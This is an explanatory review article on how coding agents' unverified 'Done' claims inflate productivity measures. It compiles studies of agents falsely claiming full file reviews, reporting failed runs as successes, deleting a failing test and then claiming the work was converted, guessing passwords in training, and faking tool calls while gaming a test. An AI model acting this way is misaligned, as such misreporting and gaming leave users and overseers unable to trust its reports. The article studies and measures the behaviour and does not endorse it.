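# How Unverified Success Claims Distort Measured Agent Productivity

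## What is an unverified success claim, and where does it enter a productivity figure?

A coding agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and work through a programming task without a person directing each step. When it stops, it normally sends its user a message about what it did. An unverified success claim is a statement in that message that the task is finished, made before anyone has independently checked the work. Researchers, AI companies and employers publish figures for how much faster or cheaper agents make software development, and many of these figures are based on such claims or on proxies such as passed tests and merged code. When the claims are wrong, the figures overstate output and understate the cost of a finished task.

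Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a session in which a developer wanted changes added to an existing pull request, a proposal to alter a project's code. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." When the developer checked the pull request, it still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again under the branch name it expected, but nothing changed. It eventually found that it had sent the work to the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on a branch in the contributor's own copy. It pushed the work to that branch, and a final check showed that the pull request pointed to the right changes and was ready to merge. The session, labelled r6748, comes from SWE-chat, a public dataset of logged work between open-source developers and coding agents.

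### The parts of the case

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and their history. A commit is a saved set of changes, a branch is a separate line of commits, and to push is to upload commits to a shared copy. An outside contributor often works in a fork, a personal copy of the whole repository. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how changes then join the project. A contributor picks an issue, such as a bug to fix or a feature to build, and submits a pull request. Another contributor, often one of the project's maintainers, reads and tests the changes and may ask for revisions. Once those are settled, somebody merges the pull request, which makes the code part of the project. "Merge" can also mean combining two lines of changes in one's own working copy,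 which is what the agent in r6748 had done.

A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. The 225 tests in r6748 checked how the code behaved, but not where the agent sent it.

The transcript is the full record of an agent's commands, the files it read and edited, and the tool output. A session in the *SWE-chat* dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains the user's prompts, the agent's replies and every tool call in between. The work report is the agent's own account of all this, usually its final message, and a busy user may read nothing else. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

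A claimed success is an attempt that the agent reports as complete. It becomes a verified success only when a check that doesn't rely on the agent's report shows that the work meets the task's requirements.

### What can be wrong with a report

Some claims are false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of one. Partly true claims, such as the one in r6748, are harder to spot. The merge was real, the tests passed and a push succeeded, but the delivery the developer wanted had not happened. Anyone who spot-checked the report by rerunning the tests would have found no problem.

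Other claims are true but unchecked. In one of Yang and colleagues' sessions, an agent installed a project's packages and reported that the installer had generated its usual lock file, without checking that the file existed. Yang and colleagues accept the claim because the installer normally generates one, and they note that a gap in the evidence does not make a statement false. But a reader of the report can't tell which unchecked claims are true. In another session, an agent tested a plugin's start-up against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. It hung on the user's next try, but the agent's evidence would have been just as weak if the plugin had started.

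An agent makes no success claim when it honestly reports failure, by writing that it cannot apply the change or by handing the customer over to a human. This kind of failure does little harm to a productivity count, because the user learns of it at once and nobody records the task as finished.

Reports can also mislead by omission. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents sets of files to review and sorted the reports on incomplete reviews into those that admitted the review was incomplete, those that explicitly claimed full coverage, and those that did neither. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, similarly note that routine reports can leave out failed attempts, workarounds and open risks, so a supervisor never learns there was something to look into.

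Here, "overclaim" has a narrow meaning, close to Smyth and colleagues' usage: a report of work or completion that the agent's own transcript contradicts, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened. An agent can overclaim and still deliver correct work, if the file it skipped didn't matter. It can also fail without overclaiming, for example if it accurately reports that every test passed, concludes that the bug is gone, and is wrong because the tests missed something. The main distortion in productivity figures comes from failures counted as successes, whether or not the agent overclaimed.

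An unverified success claim need not be intended to deceive. Smyth and colleagues compare the agent's report with its tool calls and infer nothing about motive. Advani compares the agent's statement with the state of a database. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, identify "inaccurate self-reporting" in real sessions by whether the developer objected. In r6748, the agent most likely saw a push succeed and mistook it for the one the developer had asked for. A tired programmer could have made the same mistake. It is worth asking why agents tend to announce success, but a miscounted task distorts a total by the same amount whatever the cause.

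### From "Done" to code in use

Software work passes through several stages, and a failure can surface at any of them. In r6748, the tests passed and then the agent claimed success. (On a benchmark, the evaluators run their own tests after the agent has stopped.) Next, a person has to accept the work. The failure in r6748 first surfaced at this stage, when the developer opened the pull request instead of trusting the agent's "Done". Accepted code is then merged into the project, and the stage after that is survival, meaning that the code stays in use without anyone having to withdraw or rewrite it. Yang and colleagues' account of the case ends with the pull request ready to merge.

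The common measures of agent productivity stop at different points along this path.

| Measure | What it counts | Stage where it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark pass rate | Attempts whose code passes the benchmark's tests | Tests pass | Faults outside the tests, work a reviewer would refuse |
| Task time | Hours until the work counts as finished | Anywhere from the agent's claim to readiness for merging | Checking and repair after the clock stops |
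| Merged pull requests | Proposals that enter the project | Merge | Bugs found later, code withdrawn or rewritten |
| Cost per task | Spending divided by a number of tasks | Whichever stage defines a "task" | Human checking and repair, unless the study adds them |
| Self-reported speedup | The worker's own estimate | No fixed stage | Failures the worker has not noticed |

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, asks agents to fix real issues from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. The score doesn't depend on the agent's own report, which is a strength. But passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a maintainer would accept the solution. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review solutions that had passed the automated grader, and they would have rejected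 many of them.

Measured task time depends on when the clock stops. In Becker and colleagues' randomized trial, developers logged how long each issue took until its code was ready to merge, including any changes a reviewer asked for. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses a much earlier endpoint, with a model estimating from the text of a chat how long the task took and how long it would have taken without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves out the time people spend afterwards validating the output or refining it until it is finished.

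Merged pull requests are easy to count, so they make a convenient target for managers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company that has been committed since mid-2025 to doubling the number per engineer. Under such a policy, work counts as finished when it is merged.

Cost per task is ambiguous mostly because the denominator can vary. The same total cost gives the lowest figure when divided by all attempts, a higher one when divided by the attempts the agent calls complete, and usually a still higher one when divided by those that pass an independent check. Baumann and colleagues divide by committed lines of code, which at least ties the cost to code that users chose to keep.

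A self-reported speedup has no separate stage at which a success claim enters. In a survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and, separately, how much more value they were producing. To answer, a worker has to imagine the same month without AI and decide privately what counted as finished in the actual month. METR warns that such answers are "not necessarily grounded in reality".

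Few measures reach the last stage. Baumann and colleagues calculate a "code survival rate", but it only measures whether code survives into the user's commit, which comes before merging and well before use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow the work further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. MIT Sloan's summary of the research divides software development into six stages, from writing lines of code through commits, pull requests and merges to release. Demirer and colleagues find that large gains in writing code only partly carry through to software that people use. A slow release process could produce that pattern without any false claims, so the finding doesn't show that hidden failures are the cause.

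### The measurement boundary

A study's measurement boundary is the point at which it stops counting time, cost or defects. Failures discovered before that point appear correctly in the data as extra hours or a lower success count, but failures discovered later remain there as successes.

A study that stopped counting r6748 at "Done" would have recorded one finished task and the time up to that message. If it had continued until the pull request was ready to merge, it would have recorded the same finished task but more time, including the developer's objection, the useless second push and the search for the right repository. Opening the pull request to look was a verification cost, the human time and computing used to check whether claimed work is real. Most of what followed was cleanup cost, the time and money spent repairing work that the agent had reported as done. If the developer had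 not looked, r6748 would have been a hidden failure, which is a failure reported as success that nobody catches before accepting or counting the work.

True claims also take time to verify. A developer who checks ten reports and finds nine correct has still spent time checking all ten.

A study can also use different cutoffs for different quantities. Becker and colleagues count only active work, so a task's time excludes three days of waiting for a review but includes twenty minutes of changes made afterwards. They don't count defects that appear after the merge. They justify this by saying that the projects in their trial review code strictly and that merged work there rarely contains mistakes. That justification would not apply to a team that merges code with little review.

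Ending a study before later repairs does not necessarily bias its estimate of uplift, the change in a worker's output or speed caused by access to AI. Programmers without AI also leave bugs behind, and if repairs would add the same percentage to the hours worked with and without AI, the ratio between them stays right. The estimate is biased when AI-assisted work needs proportionally more or less unseen repair than unassisted work, and researchers can't tell which from a study that ends before the repairs.

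### Two rates for the same failures

Two different rates describe how often agents report success falsely, and it is easy to quote one as though it were the other. The false-claim share, f, is the share of claimed successes that are not real successes. The false-report rate, φ (the Greek letter phi), is the share of failed attempts that the agent reports as successes. Both have the same failures on top of the fraction and differ in what lies underneath. Here is an invented batch of 100 attempts:

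| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work meets the requirements | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Work does not meet them | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The agent failed 30 times and reported 12 of those failures as successes, so φ is 12/30, or 40%. It claimed success 82 times and was wrong in 12 of them, so f is 12/82, or about 15%. Someone studying how honestly the agent reports failure would use φ, but a manager who sees only the success claims would use f, because calculating φ requires the total number of failures.

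The gap between the two depends on how often the agent really succeeds. Call that share s, and suppose, as in the table, that the agent reports every real success as one. Then

f = φ(1 − s) / (s + φ(1 − s)).

If φ stays at 40% but the work is easier, so that the agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, it makes 94 success claims, four of them false, and f drops to about 4%. On harder work, with 40 real successes, 24 of its 64 claims are false and f rises to 37.5%. The agent reports the same share of its failures as successes in all three batches, but a "Done" is much less reliable in the last. A company therefore can't apply a φ measured on one set of tasks to its own work without knowing the agent's success rate on that work.

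Real data show how far apart the rates can lie. Advani's customer-service runs contain 616 false successes among 1,730 failures, which puts φ at about 36%, but set against the 8,146 runs that succeeded the same 616 give an f of only about 7%. (This assumes that the agents reported all their real successes, and it leaves aside 361 failures with ambiguous closing messages.)

Both rates also depend on what the checker counts as success. If a patch passes its tests but a maintainer would reject it, the claim of success is false only when the maintainer is the checker, so the same set of reports can yield two values of f. Yang and colleagues measure prevalence by counting reports that contain at least one inaccurate statement. That count is neither f nor φ, because an agent can finish a task properly and still misdescribe how it did so.

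## How often do agents report work they did not finish?

Published figures for how often agents misreport their work range from about 2% to about 80%. The studies tested different agents on different tasks, but much of the spread comes from their different denominators, which include sessions, failed attempts, developers' complaints and reports. None of the headline figures is f, the share of claimed successes that are not real successes. Two of the studies published enough counts to estimate f. The estimates are below 1% for one group of tasks and about 71% for another.

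### Incomplete file reviews

Smyth and colleagues' test suite, OverclaimBench, has agents review large sets of files, a job they are able to finish but often don't. In two of the five scenarios, the agent reviews documents, either to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief or to vet mathematical proofs before sign-off. The other three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The sets contain between 100 and 519 files. Each set fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested, so lack of room doesn't explain why those models skip files. The agent delivers a one-page brief and is prompted to report how it scoped the review.

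Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each run in its maker's own command-line tool. The other four were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and all ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Twenty runs of each model in each scenario would have made 1,200 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140.

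To measure coverage, software searched the output of the agent's tool calls for lines of text that occur in only one file of the set. A file counted as touched if at least one such line appeared. This rule is very lenient, because a keyword search across the whole repository that returned one such line from a 300-line file was enough for that file to count. Reading by subagents, which are helper agents the main agent can start, also counted. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

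Even so, 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%) left at least one file untouched. A language model then used the agent's report and the list of untouched files to classify each incomplete run by what the agent had told the user. In 409 of them (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed to have covered files it hadn't. In 213 (27.5%) it didn't mention the gap, and in the remaining 152 (19.6%) it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and omissions as misleading, which together make up 80.4% of incomplete runs.

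The share of incomplete runs in which the agent did not admit the gap ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The mix of false claims and silence varied even more. Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 incomplete runs and claimed full coverage in the other 36. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 54.

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a backup job that reports success when it has failed, to test whether skipping files mattered, since the skipped files may contain nothing important. Agents missed 720 of 1,237 defects (58.2%) in runs where they falsely claimed full coverage, and 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) in runs where they touched every file. Part of this difference may come from the scenarios, because the totals pool scenarios that varied in difficulty and in how often agents skipped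 files. In a more direct comparison, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to spot it had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents missed the most defects, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted a gap, but in those runs they had warned users that the review was incomplete.

OverclaimBench's rates come from demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the sets large and scattered the evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they designed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Rates can be quite different on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test of 14 agent set-ups on small repositories, each with a one-line instruction, a shortcut that looks finished and a check hidden from the agent. In 12 runs, most set-ups never reported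 the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Twelve runs are too few to show that a single set-up rarely does this, since an agent that did it one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of never doing it in the test. But across 14 set-ups, a rate anywhere near OverclaimBench's would have been obvious.

### Completion claims checked against the end state

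Advani found 616 false successes in customer-service runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark where a model plays the customer and a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Advani sorted the closing messages of failed runs by their wording, treating phrases like "successfully" or "has been" as signs of a success claim and phrases like "I cannot" as signs of an honest failure. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200. Another 361 messages were ambiguous because they matched both sets of phrases or neither. If all of them were success claims, φ (the share of failures that the agent reports as successes) would rise from 36% to 56%, and f from about 7% to 11%.

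Agents reported success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks (15 of 442 failures). The simulated customer in the telecom tasks can check the result independently. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims but doesn't treat it as the established cause, because only one domain has this feature. Assuming the agents reported all their real successes, f is about 11% for airline tasks, 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom. φ also varied widely between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

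Advani's other source is AppWorld, where agents write code to do everyday tasks in simulated shopping, payment and music apps. When an agent finishes, it writes a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs by four older models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

The 75.8% figure for φ depends on which runs Advani excluded. Advani dropped two agent designs as uninformative because they wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the result. The 1,879 runs also exclude those that stopped without writing any status. The two remaining designs produced 1,042 such runs, and if all of them were failures, φ would fall to about 49%.

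These two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times and were wrong 1,425 times, so f is about 71%. This is ten times the tau2-bench figure, although φ is at most about twice as high. f is so much higher mainly because the AppWorld agents completed fewer of their tasks. On the same assumption about unfinished runs, they succeeded about one time in six, compared with more than four times in five for the tau2-bench agents.

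AppWorld also suggests that an agent's φ may vary with task difficulty. The agents wrote "success" after 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. If that pattern holds elsewhere, moving an agent to easier work will lower f by less than the formula predicts when φ is held constant.

### Reports from real sessions

Real sessions, unlike benchmarks, don't come with a correct answer, so someone has to work out from the transcript whether a report was true. Yang and colleagues did this for 435 work reports, each from a different randomly chosen SWE-chat session. One researcher compared the claims with the conversation and the tool records, and another checked the result. They labelled a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records could establish. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained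 two or more.

The 37% includes both minor and serious errors. A report counts among the 162 whether it miscounted to-do items or claimed a fix that was not delivered. To find out what unfaithful claims are usually about, Yang and colleagues examined a different set of 339 claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one session, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. The page still requested 100 at a time, so the change had no effect there. In another, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version.

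The rest of the 339 claims misreported counts, actions or check results (13.3%), gave faulty technical explanations (12.4%), or credited real evidence to the wrong file, source or version (8.3%). A few claims fit more than one category. Code can work even when the explanation of it is faulty, so claims that overstate success matter most when measuring productivity.

The product of 37% and 69%, about a quarter, is not a reliable estimate of the share of reports that overstate success, because the 69% comes from claims that users challenged. Users are more likely to challenge a feature that doesn't work than a miscounted list, so the random sample probably contains a larger share of minor errors.

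*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a far lower figure from partly the same data. Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, which builds tools for analysing agents' behaviour, studied 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. They found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then said that it had converted the integration tests. Most of the gap between 2% and 37% is probably because the lower figure covers only severe cases, which would rarely include a wrong count or an untested assurance.

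Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their action logs in the 5,115 of 5,851 SWE-chat sessions where this was possible. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A low share is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and few developers would want to read a list of all 59 actions. A short report can still convey the state of the task. Xu and colleagues therefore test whether a reader can recover that state from a report, which is closer to what a supervisor needs than the number of actions mentioned. The share of actions left out is also a weak warning sign, as it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

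Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their method failed their own validation check. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, and it classified 35.3% of claims overall as unsupported. When they coded 99 of the claims by hand, they agreed with the model on only 56%. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.185. Of these claims, the model had accepted 67% and the human coder 36%. The coder rejected one claim that "All tests pass" because the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

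They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%, although a judge that favors the agent too much suggests that the true share is higher. The same model helped match claims with actions for the one-in-eleven figure, but that figure is safer because matching that favors the agent would make reports look more complete than they are.

### What developers don't object to

Tang and colleagues have by far the most data, with 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes, or roughly 3,600. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were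 more common. An episode can involve several problems, and in more than a quarter of the self-reporting cases the agent had also broken an instruction, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't.

The 22.58% is a share of the problems that drew a complaint. If agents stopped making every other kind of mistake, it would rise to 100% even if the number of false reports stayed the same. So the growth in this share that Tang and colleagues observed doesn't by itself mean that false reports became more frequent.

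The 16,118 episodes include only problems that the developer noticed and told the agent about, so they leave out hidden failures. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data lack problems that developers silently worked around, and that some kinds of mistake are more likely to be missing than others. False reports of success are probably among the most likely to be missing. A developer who has told an agent to stop asking for confirmation will notice when it asks again, but a developer who believes a false report of success has less reason to check the work.

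Mistakes that an agent's own tests miss can stay hidden for a long time. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests on real open-source projects, with each request building on the code from the one before. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed. When those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, and the original mistake was rarely discovered later. Agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of those in chains. A developer who uses the software between requests might notice more mistakes, but may complain about the later request, where the fault finally showed. A study of complaints would then still miss the earlier false report.

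Two of the studies together suggest that many inaccurate reports pass without comment. Yang and colleagues began their taxonomy with 1,221 self-reporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had identified. That earlier study included 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, so developers objected to a false report in at most 21% of them. When Yang and colleagues checked one report per session, whether or not anyone had objected, 37% contained an unfaithful claim. The gap is a rough indication, not a count of hidden failures, because some of the extra claims were surely too trivial to complain about and others were unsupported without being false.

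The agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their data. Yang and colleagues rely entirely on SWE-chat for these figures, as do Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. Tang and colleagues rely on it in part, as does Zhang. The developers in SWE-chat chose to log their work in public, 82.9% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and sessions whose output the developer threw away may be missing.

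### What each percentage is a share of

Each headline figure differs from f in the top or the bottom of its fraction, and sometimes in both.

| Study | Figure | Share of what | Why it isn't f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% misleading | Reviews that left files untouched | Leaves out complete reviews, and counts silence as well as claims |
| Advani, tau2-bench | 36% false success | Failed runs | Leaves out successful runs |
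| Advani, AppWorld | 75.8% false success | Failed runs in which the agent wrote a status | Leaves out successful runs |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% with an unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | Includes misdescriptions of finished work |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.3% overstating success | Claims that users challenged and agents admitted were wrong or unsupported | Leaves out true claims and unchallenged ones |
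| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% with inaccurate self-reporting | Problems that developers objected to | Leaves out successful work and unnoticed failures |
| Zhang | About 2% with severe misrepresentation | Sessions | Leaves out milder cases, and a session may contain many success claims or none |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 9.4% mentioned | Actions in the log | Measures completeness, not truth |

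The OverclaimBench counts allow a conversion. Suppose that the task is to touch every file, and that a success claim is an explicit statement of full coverage. Agents made 409 such statements falsely. Smyth and colleagues did not record how many of the 366 complete runs also claimed to be complete, but if all of them did, there were 775 claims and

f = 409 / (409 + 366) ≈ 53%.

On these tasks, a claim to have reviewed everything was wrong slightly more often than it was right. The explicit-overclaim share of incomplete runs (409 of 774) is also 52.8%, but only because the number of complete runs (366) happens to be almost the same as the number of incomplete runs without a false claim (365). If only half of the complete runs had claimed full coverage, f would be about 69%.

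Silent runs are harder to classify. A user who asks for a review of a set of files and gets back a brief with no caveats will probably assume that the agent looked at all of them. If the 213 silent runs count as claims, 622 of 988 claims are false, and f is about 63%. Counting silent runs can change f much more for a single model. Grok-4.6 has the lowest f of the twelve models, 31%, when only explicit claims count, and one of the highest, about 78%, when silent runs count too.

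All of these values measure coverage, but a review can cover every file and still be poor. The complete runs missed about a third of the planted defects, so a checker who required the agent to find every planted defect would reject more of the claims and get a higher f.

In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave six models the same five scenarios, telling them to use subagents in 600 runs and forbidding it in another 600. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of those that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. When silence is counted as a claim of completion, f, the share of such claims that were false, fell from about 52% to 31% because many more reviews were complete. A manager who sees only the finished briefs could therefore rely on them more with subagents, even though comparing only the incomplete reviews would suggest that delegation had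 made the reports less honest.

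## Why do agents overstate success, and does it fade as models improve?

The leading explanation is how developers train agents. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to repeat what scored well. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests, and it can reward only what it can detect. If it can't distinguish finished work from a convincing report of finished work, training will strengthen both.

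### How a grader can reward a false report

Suppose an agent in training has read 60 of the 100 files it has to review. It can admit this or report that it reviewed them all. The grader gives 1 point for a complete review, half a point for an admittedly partial one, and nothing for a false claim that it catches. If it catches a share c of false claims, claiming completion earns 1 − c points on average, so the false claim scores higher than the admission whenever the grader misses more than half of them. Reading the other 40 files would also earn the full point, but it takes many more steps. Over thousands of attempts, the model drifts toward the false claim, even though no one intended it.

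Smyth and colleagues point out that difficulty makes this worse. On an easy task, the agent does the work and then reports it, so there is no false claim for the grader to mistake for real work. A long or tedious task takes more effort to do, but claiming to have done it is as easy as before.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt (2026) describes recent agents as overselling their progress, playing down problems and stopping early while implying that they have finished. They do this mostly on long, difficult work that is hard to check, and much less on ordinary short programming tasks. Greenblatt suggests that this behaviour, called apparent-success-seeking, could come from training environments that structurally reward it and then carry over into real use. Agents also seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks, where no program can check the answer, and Greenblatt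 expects that to have partly separate causes.

Lang and colleagues made the theoretical point earlier, in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They analysed training on human ratings when the rater sees only part of what happened. Such training maximises the rater's impression of how well the agent did, and an agent can improve that impression by doing better or by hiding what went badly. Smyth and colleagues cite this result to support their own account.

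OpenAI gave much the same explanation for a real model in 2025. Its o3 model had made false claims about its own actions, and OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues, who recount this history, tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change. The models explicitly claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews and failed to admit the gap in 93.6%. The training clearly didn't remove the behaviour, but it may still have helped. There is no GPT-5.6 model without this training to compare with, and a tedious task like these reviews differs from the impossible ones used in training.

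Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of the new models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a related example from training. Some tasks showed the model a login screen without supplying a password, and the grader rewarded attempts that guessed one. Anthropic then found models guessing passwords in environments without this flaw. In a wider audit, it judged that around half of its computer-use environments encouraged or allowed cheating, and it removed those from future training runs. The case shows that flawed rewards reach production training, although guessing a password isn't a false report. It is weaker evidence that the flaw caused the guessing, because every Claude model Anthropic tested tried to guess the password every time.

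Smyth and colleagues offer the training explanation for their own results but did not test it. They also describe how training could lead agents to overstate success even if the grader never made a mistake. If every training task is easy enough for the agent to finish, a model that learned to finish the work will earn the same scores as one that learned to report the work as finished. The two will behave differently only later, on harder tasks. Better graders wouldn't prevent this. The developer would have to include training tasks that agents often leave unfinished.

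### Explanations that don't depend on rewards

An agent may also misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did. Long sessions can exceed the context window, and the software then drops or summarises earlier material. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of all the problems in their sessions to lost context. However, they could not determine from the log what caused 48.17% of the inaccurate self-reports, so the true share due to lost context could be larger.

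Lost context does not explain the false claims in OverclaimBench well, since the files fit in the proprietary models' context windows. Smyth and colleagues also found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If agents were losing track of a few files, false claims of full coverage should be more common when the review was nearly complete.

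Subagents are another possible source of overstated success. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", so a main agent may be repeating a subagent's error. Subagents can't be the main cause in OverclaimBench, because most incomplete reviews were misleading even when the agents had to work alone. But they may also add to the problem, since requiring delegation raised the share of the Claude models' incomplete reviews that were misleading. For the GPT models, that share was already close to 100% without the requirement.

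Agents may also honestly misread the output of their tools, which is the most likely explanation for r6748, the session with the misdirected push. That output usually covers a single step, which can succeed while the task as a whole fails. Honest mistakes might also lead agents to report failure after succeeding, so a large excess of false success claims would be evidence against misreading. It wouldn't be decisive, because tools tend to print success messages even for steps that did nothing useful. Advani classified closing messages only from failed runs, so those data can't show how large the excess is.

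Experiments could separate the four explanations by changing one thing at a time and measuring φ, the share of failures that agents report as successes.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards apparent success | Train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the report and one with a grader that also checks the transcript | φ is lower in the second copy |
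| Lost context | Show the agent a list of its own actions just before it reports | φ falls |
| Unverified subagent reports | Forbid subagents, or make the main agent check their work | φ falls |
| Misread tool output | Have the tools state whether the whole task succeeded, as well as the step | φ falls |

Smyth and colleagues ran a version of the subagent experiment. The training experiment is the most informative and the most expensive, and few besides AI companies could run it at full scale. It would also need a transcript that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

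Until someone runs such experiments, the training explanation best fits the OverclaimBench pattern, in which false claims appear at every level of coverage, with or without subagents. Misreading better explains some individual sessions. The causes can combine, since a model trained to sound as if its work is finished may be less likely to recheck an ambiguous result.

### Whether newer models do it less

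Tang and colleagues found that the number of problems developers complained about per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Their fitted line drops by 0.000264 a day, or about 0.12 over the period, which is large compared with the average of 0.132 for agents built into code editors. Some of the drop may reflect a change of tools, because command-line agents, which drew only 0.051 complaints per message, make up more of the later data.

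Over the same months, inaccurate self-reporting and breaking explicit instructions grew as shares of the problems, while the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and responses that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. The shift is consistent with the training explanation, but also with the simpler possibility, mentioned earlier, that other mistakes became rarer.

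The growth is uncertain. It is statistically significant when all sessions are pooled, but not within editor or command-line sessions alone. The trend is upward in both. Self-reporting accounts for 26.66% of the problems with command-line agents and 20.36% of those with editor agents, so a shift toward the command line would raise the pooled share even if neither kind of agent changed.

Developers complain about false reports more often per message in editors, although these reports make up a larger share of complaints at the command line. Multiplying each share by the matching complaint rate gives roughly 2.7 complaints about self-reporting per 100 messages in editors and 1.4 at the command line.

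Anthropic's own measurements show a decline. For the September 2026 card, Anthropic ran an automated classifier over training episodes to find final reports that contradicted what the model had done. In environments shared across models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The other recent models measured between 0.16% and 0.30%, so most of the improvement came early, and Mythos 5.1 isn't clearly better than its immediate predecessors.

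These percentages are low partly because Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, and partly because the denominator includes every episode, successful or not. The denominator also makes the trend harder to interpret. If an agent succeeds on a share s of tasks and reports a share φ of its failures as successes, false success reports make up φ(1 − s) of all attempts. If the agent then fails 70% less often, that figure falls by 70% even if φ stays the same, which is about the size of the drop from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1.

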